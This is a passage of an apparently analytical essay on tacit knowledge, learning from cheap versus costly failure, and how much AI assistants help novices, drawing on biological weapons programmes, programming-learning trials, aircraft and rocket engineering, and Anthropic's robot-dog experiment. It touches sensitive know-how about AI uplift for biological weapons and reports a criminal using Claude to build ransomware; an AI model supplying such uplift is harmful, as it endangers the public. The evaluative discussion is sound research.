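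Ben Ouagrham-Gormley developed this argument in a later book, and Eden describes its evidence in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). In the Soviet programme, rigid planning and political interference led people to focus on following procedure, and sometimes to fake results. People who fake results get no useful feedback from their failures. Yet the Soviet programme still produced biological agents in very large quantities. The American programme was poorly coordinated and had low priority, and it remained weak. Eden also asks whether the argument will hold for newer biotechnology, which may require less skill.

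Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, found that information technology had eroded some kinds of tacit knowledge, presumably because demonstrations are easier to share online than in a printed article. But they warned that analysts who ignore the remaining know-how will misjudge the threat.

These arguments concern teams of trained scientists with salaries, buildings and years to work. Government programmes could continue after many failures, so their history can't show what a person with few attempts would achieve. It does suggest that an organisation may fail repeatedly and learn little, which fits Yin and colleagues' finding that the number of failures did not distinguish people who later succeeded from those who did not.

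*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2026) describes a Soviet factory that needed five years to produce a weapon, despite having extensive written procedures from the institute that designed it. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Even with this help, the factory needed three years of experiments to adapt the procedure to its equipment, staff and surroundings, because the designers had never worked there.

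### What an AI assistant changes

In the same article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extends the argument to AI, objecting that forecasts of AI-assisted weapons treat access to instructions as skill. She gives several reasons for doubting this, and better AI models would affect each of them differently.

Her objection that novices can't recognise bad advice is about information. Chatbots make mistakes, and a beginner has no independent way to spot them. The objection was strong for the mid-2025 models that Rodriguez and colleagues studied, but it weakens as models become more accurate. If bad advice were the only obstacle, a sufficiently accurate model would help novices a great deal even if they could make only one attempt.

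She also argues that correct instructions do not give a learner manual skill or the ability to adjust to local conditions. An AI assistant can explain a movement or suggest an adjustment, but the learner still has to practice it, so the assistant's benefit should depend on how many attempts the learner can make.

Finally, she argues that no single person holds all the know-how a programme requires. Some of it belongs to teams and is lost when they break up. Neither better instructions nor more practice by one person would solve this, although an assistant with broad knowledge might supply some of what the missing colleagues knew. Sandbrink suggested this early on, in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). He expected AI assistants to help with undocumented tips and with knowledge spread across disciplines, but to help little with physical skill.

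In the RAND publication *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a safeguard. According to Turner's *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), Brent and McKelvey divide tacit knowledge into separate capabilities that people could describe in words, and argue that an AI model could then provide guidance on each.

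This is mostly a claim about what people can write down, and the Collins studies partly support it. Someone could have written down that rough electrodes would work, or that trial runs did not need the best vacuum. But having a description of a skill is different from having the skill. Brent and McKelvey questioned three AI models from 2024 about a laboratory task and judged the guidance accurate, but no novice tried to follow it in their test.

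They also cite a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who taught himself from online sources. Turner attributes his success partly to persistence and learning from failure, so the case is evidence about practice as well as written information. One success is not enough to judge how often people with the same information fail, since those who give up rarely leave a record. Olvera's counterexample is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had an estimated $1 billion and trained specialists but harmed nobody in its attempted biological attack. One of her readers replied that the cult was unusually incompetent, so its failure may not be typical either.

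Jia and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, distinguish routine technique from expert judgement. They estimate that people learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, that learning to carry out a whole procedure in the right order and on time takes weeks to months, and that learning to adapt one to new equipment or local conditions takes months to years. They agree that expert judgement is an obstacle for novices, but argue that some dangerous work does not require it.

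The roughly 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in engineering biology each year have been cited as evidence that basic skills are common. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but they are weaker evidence about people who learn alone, because most students have teachers, working equipment and someone to ask when an experiment fails.

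Olvera writes that students sometimes try more than 50 times before they can use a pipette properly. Fifty tries at moving coloured water from one tube to another might take an afternoon and cost almost nothing, so her figure is compatible with an estimate that the skill takes days to learn. A skill that needs many attempts can still be easy to acquire if the attempts are quick and inexpensive and the learner can see straight away whether they worked. Most people could not make 50 attempts if each took a week.

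Jia and colleagues and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagree less about how people learn than their titles suggest. An estimate that adapting a procedure takes months to years is consistent with the three years the Soviet factory spent on it. They disagree mainly about which skills a harmful outcome requires, a question that no general theory of tacit knowledge can answer.

People disagree about how much AI will erode tacit knowledge partly because they use the term differently. Someone who uses it mainly for know-how that nobody has written down will expect AI to erode it quickly, while someone who uses it for know-how that words can't convey will expect AI to make little difference.

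AI companies' tests have tended to use the first meaning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) tests tacit knowledge with multiple-choice questions whose obscure answers a person could find only by tracking down specialists. Its troubleshooting questions have answers that, according to OpenAI, only people who have tried the procedure would know. Every model in the comparison scored above 63%, the score of a PhD biologist at the 80th percentile, so the models already had a good deal of supposedly tacit knowledge. But multiple-choice answers can contain only knowledge that someone can write down, so the test can't measure how much practice a user would still need.

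Jia and colleagues estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision but weeks without it, so a more informative test would compare novices learning a harmless technique with a chatbot, with a supervisor or alone. A supervisor gives advice beforehand, watches the attempt and explains what went wrong. A chatbot can give advice and try to explain a failure, but in most cases it has not seen what happened. If novices with a chatbot learned almost as quickly as those with a supervisor, that would mean they had mainly lacked information. If they took nearly as long as those working alone, that would mean they had needed someone to watch them, or more tries.

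## Software: where beginners can fail cheaply

A beginner who writes a small program can usually fail as often as they like, because each run is quick, crashes produce error messages and bad changes are easy to undo. If novices learn from an assistant because they can fail with little consequence, AI should teach them more about programming than about laboratory work. In trials so far, AI has often helped beginners finish programs, but on average they have not learned more than beginners who worked without it.

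Some software failures do serious damage. A programmer who tries a change on a shop's live website may stop customers from paying, and a command that deletes the only copy of a database can't be undone. Experienced programmers avoid most of these failures by testing changes on a copy first, but a beginner may not know to make one.

Beginners can easily introduce security flaws without noticing them. A website that lets strangers read its customers' addresses can run for years without showing the beginner who built it an error message. Extra attempts don't help, because every attempt looks like a success. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) warns that people without programming expertise may treat code as correct because it runs, and that AI-generated code can look right despite deeper faults.

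### Children learning Python

In an early trial with complete beginners, AI greatly improved their work and did no measurable harm to their learning. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) taught Python programming to 69 people aged 10 to 17 who had never written code as text. Over three weeks, they worked through up to 45 tasks. In each, they wrote a short program and then modified a working one.

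While writing code, 33 of the learners could use Codex, an OpenAI model that turned English descriptions into code. The other 36 could not, and nobody could use it for the modifications. The researchers had paired learners with similar scores on a test of Scratch, a language made of visual blocks, and randomly chose one member of each pair to get Codex.

Learners with Codex scored 80% on the writing tasks, compared with 44% for those without it. They also took less time (210 seconds per task, compared with 361) and encountered fewer errors (1.28 per task, compared with 2.17). But these scores measure the learner and Codex together. Codex could solve 41 of the 45 tasks from the task description alone, and learners submitted its code unchanged in about half of the tasks where they used it.

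The researchers then tested everyone without Codex. The day after training ended, the two groups scored almost the same at writing code (61% with earlier Codex access and 63% without). A week later the Codex group was ahead, 59% to 50%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Learners who had done well on the Scratch test seemed to benefit more. A week after training, those who had used Codex scored 86% at writing code, compared with 63% for those who hadn't used it. Among learners with low Scratch scores, Codex made almost no difference (34% and 36%). These subgroups had only 16 to 18 people each, and the researchers made many such comparisons, so the result is tentative. It would make sense, though, if people need to understand some programming before they can learn from code they didn't write.

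Even the learners with Codex got a lot of practice, because they had to change a program by hand after each writing task. Human instructors also told both groups what was wrong with their rejected submissions. A beginner at home with a chatbot has no instructor and can skip the practice.

### Developers learning an unfamiliar library

Adults who used AI without any required practice learned less. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They already knew how to program, and more than half had at least seven years' experience.

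Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and could run their code as often as they wanted. All had written instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could produce correct code for both tasks on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood Trio's main concepts and could read Trio code and find mistakes in it.

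The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs Tamkin. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished the second task, while four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time.

An earlier pilot with 20 people found a larger benefit. Within the time limit, 90% of the AI group finished, compared with 60% of the control group, some of whom got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints to the instructions for the main study, and 22 of the 26 people in the control group finished. The samples are small, but the comparison suggests that a few written hints can provide much of an assistant's benefit to completion rates.

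The median participant encountered one error during the tasks with AI and three without it. Many errors were typos, but some reflected a misunderstanding of Trio. For example, one warning appears when the programmer forgets to make the program wait for a function to finish. Anyone who works out how to fix it has learned an idea that the quiz tested.

Shen and Tamkin attribute the control group's better scores to encountering and fixing more errors. Their data fit this explanation, but they did not vary the number of errors independently of access to AI. The control group also spent more time writing code, which may have taught them something even when the code worked the first time.

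The researchers watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
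| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as the control group. They ran into many errors, but they used the assistant for advice beforehand and diagnosed the errors themselves.

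The people who relied on the assistant to diagnose failures had the lowest scores and took the longest. This is some evidence against the hypothesis that assistants teach mainly by explaining failures. In the soldering example, a better explanation raised the learner's own chance of success on the next attempt. A chatbot that returns corrected code makes the next run more likely to work, but the learner may understand no more than before.

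However, only four people used the assistant this way, and they chose to do so. People who already find a task confusing are more likely to ask for help repeatedly, so the four may have scored low because they were more confused to begin with.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants had been told to work as fast as they could with a library they might never need again. They might have tried harder to learn the library if their job had required it. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to reduce learning more, since agents can write, run and correct a program on their own. An agent's failed attempts still do little harm, but the beginner may never see them.

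### Better programs without more learning

Other research on programming students has also found better performance with AI but no reliable gain in learning. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 participants, most of them university or school students. Students who had learned with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher in exams than those who had learned without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

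The AI group scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than the comparison group when students could use AI in the exam, but 0.06 lower when they could not, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Only three of the studies allowed AI in the exam, and six of the ten were quasi-experiments, so some of the groups may have differed from the start.

Bassner and colleagues compared students who solved a programming task without AI, with a general chatbot, or with a tutor that gave advice but not the solution. According to Contractor and Reyes's summary of the results for 275 students, those who used AI scored better on the exercise but learned no more than those who did not.

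*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who used ChatGPT for programming tasks with 26 who did not. The ChatGPT users performed better and took an average of 16 minutes instead of 24. Immediately afterwards, 48% of them could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the others. Remembering a line is different from being able to program, and people remember text better if they wrote it themselves. But a student who can't recall any of the code will find it harder to work out later why it fails.

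The form of AI assistance may matter more than its presence. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a trial with 54 learners in three groups. One group used a system that combined AI teaching with the chance to run and debug code, another used a language model set up as a teacher, and the third used an ordinary language model. A week later, everyone attempted two unfamiliar problems that required the algorithms they had studied. The learners who could run and debug code had improved most, whether they had started with high or low scores. All three groups had AI, so the trial can't show whether any of them learned more than they would have without it.

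Together, these results count against the simplest version of the hypothesis. Beginners lose about as little from a failed attempt in programming as they would in any field, yet access to AI has not reliably taught them more.

One reason may be that the control group can also fail without losing much. As in the soldering example, better diagnosis helps less once unaided learners have had enough attempts to work things out. An assistant's explanations might therefore teach the most in a field where people can make several attempts but can't easily interpret the failures.

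The other likely reason is that cheap attempts let people finish without understanding what they have done. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a study of livestreamed "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want to an AI and mostly don't read the code it writes. One user pasted 31 error messages in a row into the assistant. Ruining 31 circuit boards at $15 each would have cost $465, and most beginners would have stopped to think long before spending that much.

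Many programmers leave diagnosis to the assistant. *Programming by Chat* (2026) analysed 11,579 real sessions and found that people reporting a failure rarely identified a cause in the code and often wrote only something like "still not working". If the assistant writes the code, diagnoses its faults and checks the repair, nobody else is in a position to notice its mistakes.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that people build skills through the effortful parts of a task, so an assistant that takes over those parts also removes chances to learn. This fits Shen and Tamkin's results, but not all effort is useful. A beginner who spends an hour looking for a missing bracket may learn little except to check for brackets. The Codex trial suggests that an assistant can remove some of this work without harming learning, as long as people still have to do something with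 the code.

Whether the lost learning matters depends on what the person wants. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman with no programming background who built an app for organising school trips. The AI made significant mistakes, but she tested the app and got the bugs fixed without expert help. She wanted an app and didn't particularly need to become a programmer. A single case can't show how often this works, especially since failed attempts are rarely published.

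AI companies' threat reports describe similar cases involving malicious software. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal who seemed unable to write such software alone had used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and had sold it to others. Such reports show that a person with little skill can sometimes produce working malware. They can't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same person would have achieved with a search engine, existing software or a hired programmer. They also can't give a success rate, because a company sees only its own users and investigates only the misuse it detects. The company usually has to infer a user's skill from their messages.

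### Experienced developers and the limits of self-report

Trials with professionals have measured speed more often than learning, and their results vary widely. Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024).

The research organisation METR found the opposite the following year. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut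 it by 20%.

That slowdown probably no longer holds. In a follow-up trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time ten of the original developers took by 18%, although the plausible range ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For 47 newly recruited developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with a range from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Based on conversations with the developers, METR thinks AI was probably speeding them up more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

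People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers' estimates had been in the first trial. Beginners have even less basis for comparison, so a trial that asks them how much AI helped may mostly measure their confidence.

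Control groups that don't use AI are also becoming harder to find. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants not supposed to use AI used it anyway, which would tend to hide any difference between the groups. The researchers eventually moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

The setting also seems to affect the results. Maier and colleagues found that AI raised productivity by 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, but by only 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Neither of the last two figures differed reliably from zero. Laboratory tasks tend to be short and self-contained. In a large existing project, code that runs may still be unacceptable because it is hard to maintain or doesn't fit with the rest, and the programmer may not learn this until a colleague reviews it.

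### Better advice as a rival explanation

AI models may give better advice about programming than about other practical skills. If so, that could be the main reason AI helps people finish programs, rather than how often they can try.

AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a scoring system rates each attempt, and training makes the more successful approaches more likely. This works particularly well for code because a computer can run tests on each attempt and score it automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, attributes gains in coding and mathematics to this method, but adds that it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

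Quick, harmless failures therefore help both the beginner and the model, which can attempt the same kind of problem many times in training. These two advantages usually occur together, so we can't tell from a large benefit of AI in software alone which one produced it. In the Codex trial, better advice could account for most of the gain on the code-writing tasks, since a learner who copied Codex's first answer would usually have been right.

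In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that tests of easily verified tasks are a misleading guide to its progress on other work.

Part of the evidence comes from AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, in which researchers gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors rejected both attempts. The agents proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them on the basis of poor data, and mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats.

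Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written what they were judging and may have preferred their own approach. But METR's tests had a similar result. When it asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

The gap may be smaller for practical skills than this evidence suggests, because a circuit board either works or doesn't, while the quality of a research question is a matter of judgement. Much laboratory work also has a clear result, but attempts are slow and expensive, so a model can't easily make thousands of them during training and its advice may be worse.

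Reinforcement learning can't fully explain why models give good programming advice, either. Codex learned mainly from millions of lines of public code, and that was enough to solve most of the beginners' tasks. Programmers publish an unusual amount of what they know, including their mistakes and other people's corrections, so much of what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge has been written down in programming. Laboratory workers tend to publish experiments that succeeded, so a model has fewer descriptions of failure to learn from.

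Software would be convenient for separating the effect of good advice from that of low-stakes attempts, because researchers can raise the stakes of failure without putting anyone in danger. They could give beginners the same assistant, limit some to three runs of each program, and compare them all with matching groups who have no assistant. The *AI Cosmos* trial comes close by comparing learners who could run and debug code with others who had only a language model, but its groups also received different teaching.

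## Physical engineering: chips, aircraft, rockets and a robot

A failed attempt may force an engineer to order a new part or rebuild a wing, whereas a programmer can undo one with a keystroke. Engineers have some control over how much time and money they lose, because they can choose materials that are easy to mend or try an idea in simulation first. Research and first-hand accounts from before AI assistants describe what some engineers gained from these choices.

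### Chips that designers could reprogram

In the 1990s, designers who needed a chip for a new product could choose between an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) and an electrically programmable logic device (EPLD). A factory makes an ASIC to order, so correcting a mistake means paying for another manufacturing run and waiting for the new chips. An EPLD comes ready-made, and the designer loads a configuration that determines what it does. If the circuit doesn't work correctly, the designer can change the configuration and test it again at their desk.

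*Managing Experimentation in the Design of New Products* (Thomke, 1998) compared similar projects that used the two technologies. According to *Get It Wrong the First Time, Says Harvard Professor* (1998), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Thomke began with a field study at a Massachusetts technology firm and then sent out a questionnaire that hundreds of designers across the United States answered.

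The ASIC projects took 2.2 times as many person-months as the EPLD projects, whose designers went through many prototypes. Thomke attributes just over 43% of the gap to differences in how the two groups experimented. If an EPLD project took ten person-months, a similar ASIC project would take 22, and about five of the extra 12 would be due to those differences.

That share is the closest the study comes to isolating the effect of inexpensive iteration. The rest of the gap has other causes, which could include the work of preparing a design for a factory. Thomke also did not assign the chips at random. A firm is more likely to pay for a custom chip if it expects to sell many or needs unusually high performance, and such projects may be harder in ways that a questionnaire doesn't capture.

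Thomke's results suggest that when failure is expensive, people work more slowly even if nothing fails. A designer who can't afford a second manufacturing run has to spend longer looking for mistakes before the first one. The results don't show that anyone learned more from failing more often, because the designers were professionals and Thomke measured their effort rather than what they learned.

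ASIC designers could still fail inexpensively in simulation. A simulated failure is also easier to diagnose, because a simulation typically produces more and better data per run than a test of a real circuit. But simulations are often less accurate than prototypes and can take much longer to run the same test. Thomke therefore recommends starting with simulation, while a design has many errors that can be found quickly that way, and switching to prototypes once they are more efficient for finding the remaining errors.

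Designers did not always follow this rule. INFORMS reports that some stopped simulating too early because the time set aside for it had run out, and that rivalry between simulation and prototype teams also made the rule harder to follow. A beginner with an AI assistant could make the same mistake by ordering parts too soon. The assistant can work from a record of every signal in the circuit while the design is still in a simulator, but it may have only a description of what the board failed to do once the beginner has built it.

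### An aircraft that a team could mend with tape

The American engineer Paul MacCready reduced the cost of a crash by changing the aircraft. In 1959, the British industrialist Henry Kremer had offered a prize for human-powered flight in a figure of eight around two pylons half a mile apart. The pilot had to clear a ten-foot hurdle at the start and finish.

In an oral history recorded in 2003, MacCready recalled that other teams had built about a dozen aircraft, which flew perhaps 500 or 1,000 feet and crashed when they tried to turn. The British and Japanese aircraft were so complex that repairs took about six months. By 1976 nobody had won the prize, which had risen to £50,000. MacCready became interested because he owed about $100,000 after helping a relative's boat company borrow money.

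MacCready's main idea came from hang gliders. The power an aircraft needs for level flight is its weight multiplied by the speed at which it would sink in a glide. Lift is proportional to the area of the wing and to the square of the airspeed. If the length and width of a hang glider's wing triple while the glider's weight stays the same, the wing area increases ninefold and the glider can fly at a third of its former speed. At the same glide angle, it also sinks a third as fast, so it needs a third of the power. MacCready estimated that a hang glider with a 30-foot wingspan needed about 1.25 horsepower. One with a 90-foot wingspan would need about 0.4, roughly what a very good cyclist can produce.

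The Gossamer Condor, which he and his friends built, was mostly aluminium tubes, wire and thin plastic film. It flew a few feet above the ground at about the speed of a jogger, so safety had little influence on the design. In the case study *The Gossamer Condor and Albatross*, Burke (1980), a member of the team, describes "hundreds of flights and many crashes" and attributes the aircraft's success mainly to quick repairs and slow flight.

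Accounts of the repair time vary, probably because they refer to different amounts of damage. In *Human-Powered Flight* (1998), a joint lecture with Langford at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), MacCready said that the team could tape a broom handle over a broken tube and be flying again in five minutes. Lambie, who put much of the aircraft together, expected a snapped wing spar to take a few hours to repair (*Gossamer Condor*, 1978). AeroVironment, MacCready's company, says in its own account, also titled *Gossamer Condor*, that the aircraft could fly again within 24 hours of a crash.

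The team made about 150 flights at its first airfield in around three months. If a crash on the first day had taken six months to repair, the team would have made only one flight in that time. On 23 August 1977, a year after MacCready had the idea, the cyclist and hang-glider pilot Bryan Allen flew the Condor around the course and won the prize.

Extra flights did not solve the hardest problem, which was that the aircraft wouldn't turn. When the pilot used the controls, it carried on straight ahead or slid sideways to the ground. The team tried rudders on the wingtips, a sail on top and several kinds of flap. None of these worked in a computer model either, and the results did not show what would.

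MacCready then glued together a small balsa-wood model and pushed it around his swimming pool. Every aircraft moves some of the surrounding air along with it. This air normally weighs very little compared with the aircraft, but the Condor was so large and light that the air weighed about four times as much as the aircraft. Water exaggerated the effect because it is far denser than air. Within five minutes, MacCready had a good idea of how to reduce the effect by making the wingtips smaller. Months of flying had shown that something was wrong, but he needed the pool test to identify the cause.

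The aircraft also had to twist its wing in the opposite direction from an ordinary aeroplane. Lambie says he suggested this after watching a glider pilot do something similar, while MacCready remembered working it out by calculation. Either way, the solution depended on knowledge that had not come from the failed flights.

Another failure shows how much experience a diagnosis can require. During one promising attempt at the prize, the Condor's wing began to tremble near the final turn and the spar snapped. Lambie attributes the break to swirling air left by a crop-dusting plane that had landed four or five minutes earlier. MacCready's company had studied such wakes for the US government, so the team was unusually well prepared to recognise one. Beginners might well have blamed a weak spar and fitted a heavier one. A chatbot could have suggested turbulence as a possible cause, but a beginner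 who had forgotten the crop duster would have had little reason to believe it.

One success isn't enough to show that quick repairs won the prize. MacCready's design also needed very little power, Allen was an exceptional pilot, and MacCready said that the most important thing in the project was "lots of luck". Nobody built the same aircraft with a slow-to-mend structure for comparison, and teams that repaired their aircraft quickly but never won would have left fewer accounts.

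An MIT team's aircraft, Chrysalis, also made many flights, about 350, but without a crash or serious rebuild, according to John Langford, who gave the other half of the MacCready and Langford lecture. The builders had received many tips from MacCready, based on the Condor and its successor, the Gossamer Albatross. This advice from people who had already crashed may have spared the students some failures. But Chrysalis was a different design, and the team did not seriously expect it to win a prize.

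Quick repairs were also a much less useful way to learn once a crash could hurt someone. Before Allen flew the Albatross across the English Channel in 1979, the team had to plan how to rescue him from the sea. MacCready's later solar-powered aircraft reached 11,000 feet on a flight from Paris to England. A broken wing at that height could kill the pilot, so the aircraft had to be strong enough to survive gusts.

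The team gave up some understanding to get the prize sooner. Burke writes that they attacked only the most obvious problems, and that MacCready refused to pursue interesting research along the way. As a result, some of the basic technical data that engineers expect for a new aircraft do not exist. Like the woman who used AI to build an app for school trips, they got the working product they wanted.

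### What rocket failures teach an organisation

An exploded rocket can't be repaired, but organisations that launch rockets may learn more from each failure because it is so expensive. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, concluded that these organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that the lessons from failures lasted longer.

Madsen and Desai's records covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426, or about one in 11, failed, according to a summary in strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had already had a failure were less likely to fail on later launches than organisations that had not. Madsen and Desai estimated that, a year later, an organisation kept 89% of what it had learned from a failure but only 34% of what it had learned from a success. These percentages come from a statistical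 model of how quickly past launches stopped predicting later results, not from tests of what the engineers remembered.

Two space shuttle flights illustrate the argument. In 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. In January 2003, foam broke off again during the launch of Columbia, and this time the damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. Investigators went through 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes.

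The two launches produced similar evidence about the foam, but NASA studied it closely only after people had died. Expensive failures can therefore teach more per attempt than cheap ones, because people try harder to explain them. The programmer who pasted 31 error messages into a chatbot had little reason to think about any of them, whereas a beginner who ruins an expensive part has much more reason to work out why, but no team of investigators to help. An AI assistant might be particularly useful to that beginner if the broken part offers some evidence of what went wrong.

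In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai advises organisations to study small failures and near misses before a major failure occurs, though he does not recommend failing on purpose. The foam on Atlantis was a near miss of this kind, and a circuit board that works but runs hotter than its designer expected is another.

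The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, however. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) applied a standard method from this field to artificial data in which nobody learned anything, and still found strong, statistically significant learning from failure. They name the rocket study among several that used similar methods. When they applied improved methods to records of liver transplants, they found no direct evidence of learning from failure.

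Such an error can arise, for example, if an organisation fails exactly once in 20 launches, purely by bad luck. Its count of earlier failures is zero at the launch that fails and one at every later launch, all of which succeed. An analyst who compares launches at the two counts may conclude that the organisation learned from the failure.

Bennett and Snyder did not reanalyse the launches, so Madsen and Desai may still be right. But the 89% and 34% figures are too uncertain to rely on, and the shuttle comparison is only one case.

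Even if the result is correct, it may not apply to novices. In *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, Schulze, Barlow and Angus say that earlier research shows organisations learning from failure where failures are rare and their causes fairly clear. They are unsure whether organisations also learn when failures are common and hard to explain, and suggest that failures might sometimes reduce the chance of later success. Most beginners fail often and struggle to work out why, so their situation is closer to the second case.

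### Programming a robot dog with and without Claude

In August 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude could help people program a robot they had never used (*Project Fetch*, 2025). The company randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none with extensive experience with robots, into two teams of four. Both teams had one day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, and the other could use the internet but not Claude.

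The teams began by steering the robot with the manufacturer's controller, a task on which Anthropic expected AI assistance to give no advantage. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, receive data from its camera and its lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program for steering it. Finally, they had to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

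The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the team without it completed six. On the four programming tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other took 361. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude came closer. Its robot could find the ball, walk to it and move it around, but not bring it back.

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There were several ways to connect, and the information online was often wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim and rejected the easiest method early on, much as learners do in Denrell and March's theory. They had still not connected by lunch. The organisers eventually gave them a hint, which probably reduced Claude's measured advantage. One member then spent most of the rest of the day getting data from the lidar.

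The team without Claude mainly lacked information that somebody else already had. A failed attempt to connect also leaves the robot undamaged, and the next attempt can start within minutes. As in the software trials, good advice could therefore explain the benefit of AI just as well as the ease of retrying could.

Once connected to the camera, the team without Claude was faster at two tasks. They wrote their steering program sooner, although it showed the operator only occasional still images, while the other team's showed live video. They also finished their program for tracking the robot's position sooner. The team with Claude had almost solved that problem, but their map came out flipped. They switched to a completely different approach instead of correcting the map, and when that failed, they went back to fix the original.

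They could take this detour because Claude made it easy to start again. The team produced about nine times as much code as its rival, and Anthropic notes that some of that code was a distraction. In Yin and colleagues' model, the people who stagnated also made more changes than those who improved.

Nobody tested what the participants had learned. People on both teams guessed that those without Claude would do better on a quiz about the robot's software library, which would match Shen and Tamkin's results with programmers. Members of the team without Claude asked each other 44% more questions, while those on the team with Claude tended to work separately, each with their own copy of it.

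Some software mistakes had physical consequences. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, without noticing that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone. In a program that ran only on a screen, the same arithmetic error would have produced a wrong number. A beginner working alone with a heavier machine might have had no one to stop the machine in time.

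Another failure appeared only when the team tried its program in the real setting. They had trained the program to recognise their green ball, and it worked well in tests. But the robot had to bring the ball to a patch of artificial grass, which was also green, and at first it couldn't tell the two apart. More tests of the same kind would have made the team more confident without revealing the problem, as with a circuit board tested on a cool bench.

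The experiment is too small to give a reliable estimate of uplift. The members of each team worked together, so there were only two results to compare, and one unusually skilled person could account for much of the difference. The participants were also unlike most novices. They could already program, and they used Claude every day, so those who had to work without it were at an unusual disadvantage. Anthropic expects a smaller gap among people less familiar with AI.

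Ten months later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported a second phase in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the programming without a human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first instruction and approved the model's commands. Anthropic had tried this before the original experiment with Opus 4.1, the model the first team used, but it got stuck connecting to the robot. Opus 4.7 connected without difficulty. Its times are averages of three trials.

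| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| The same four and one more | Did not finish | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
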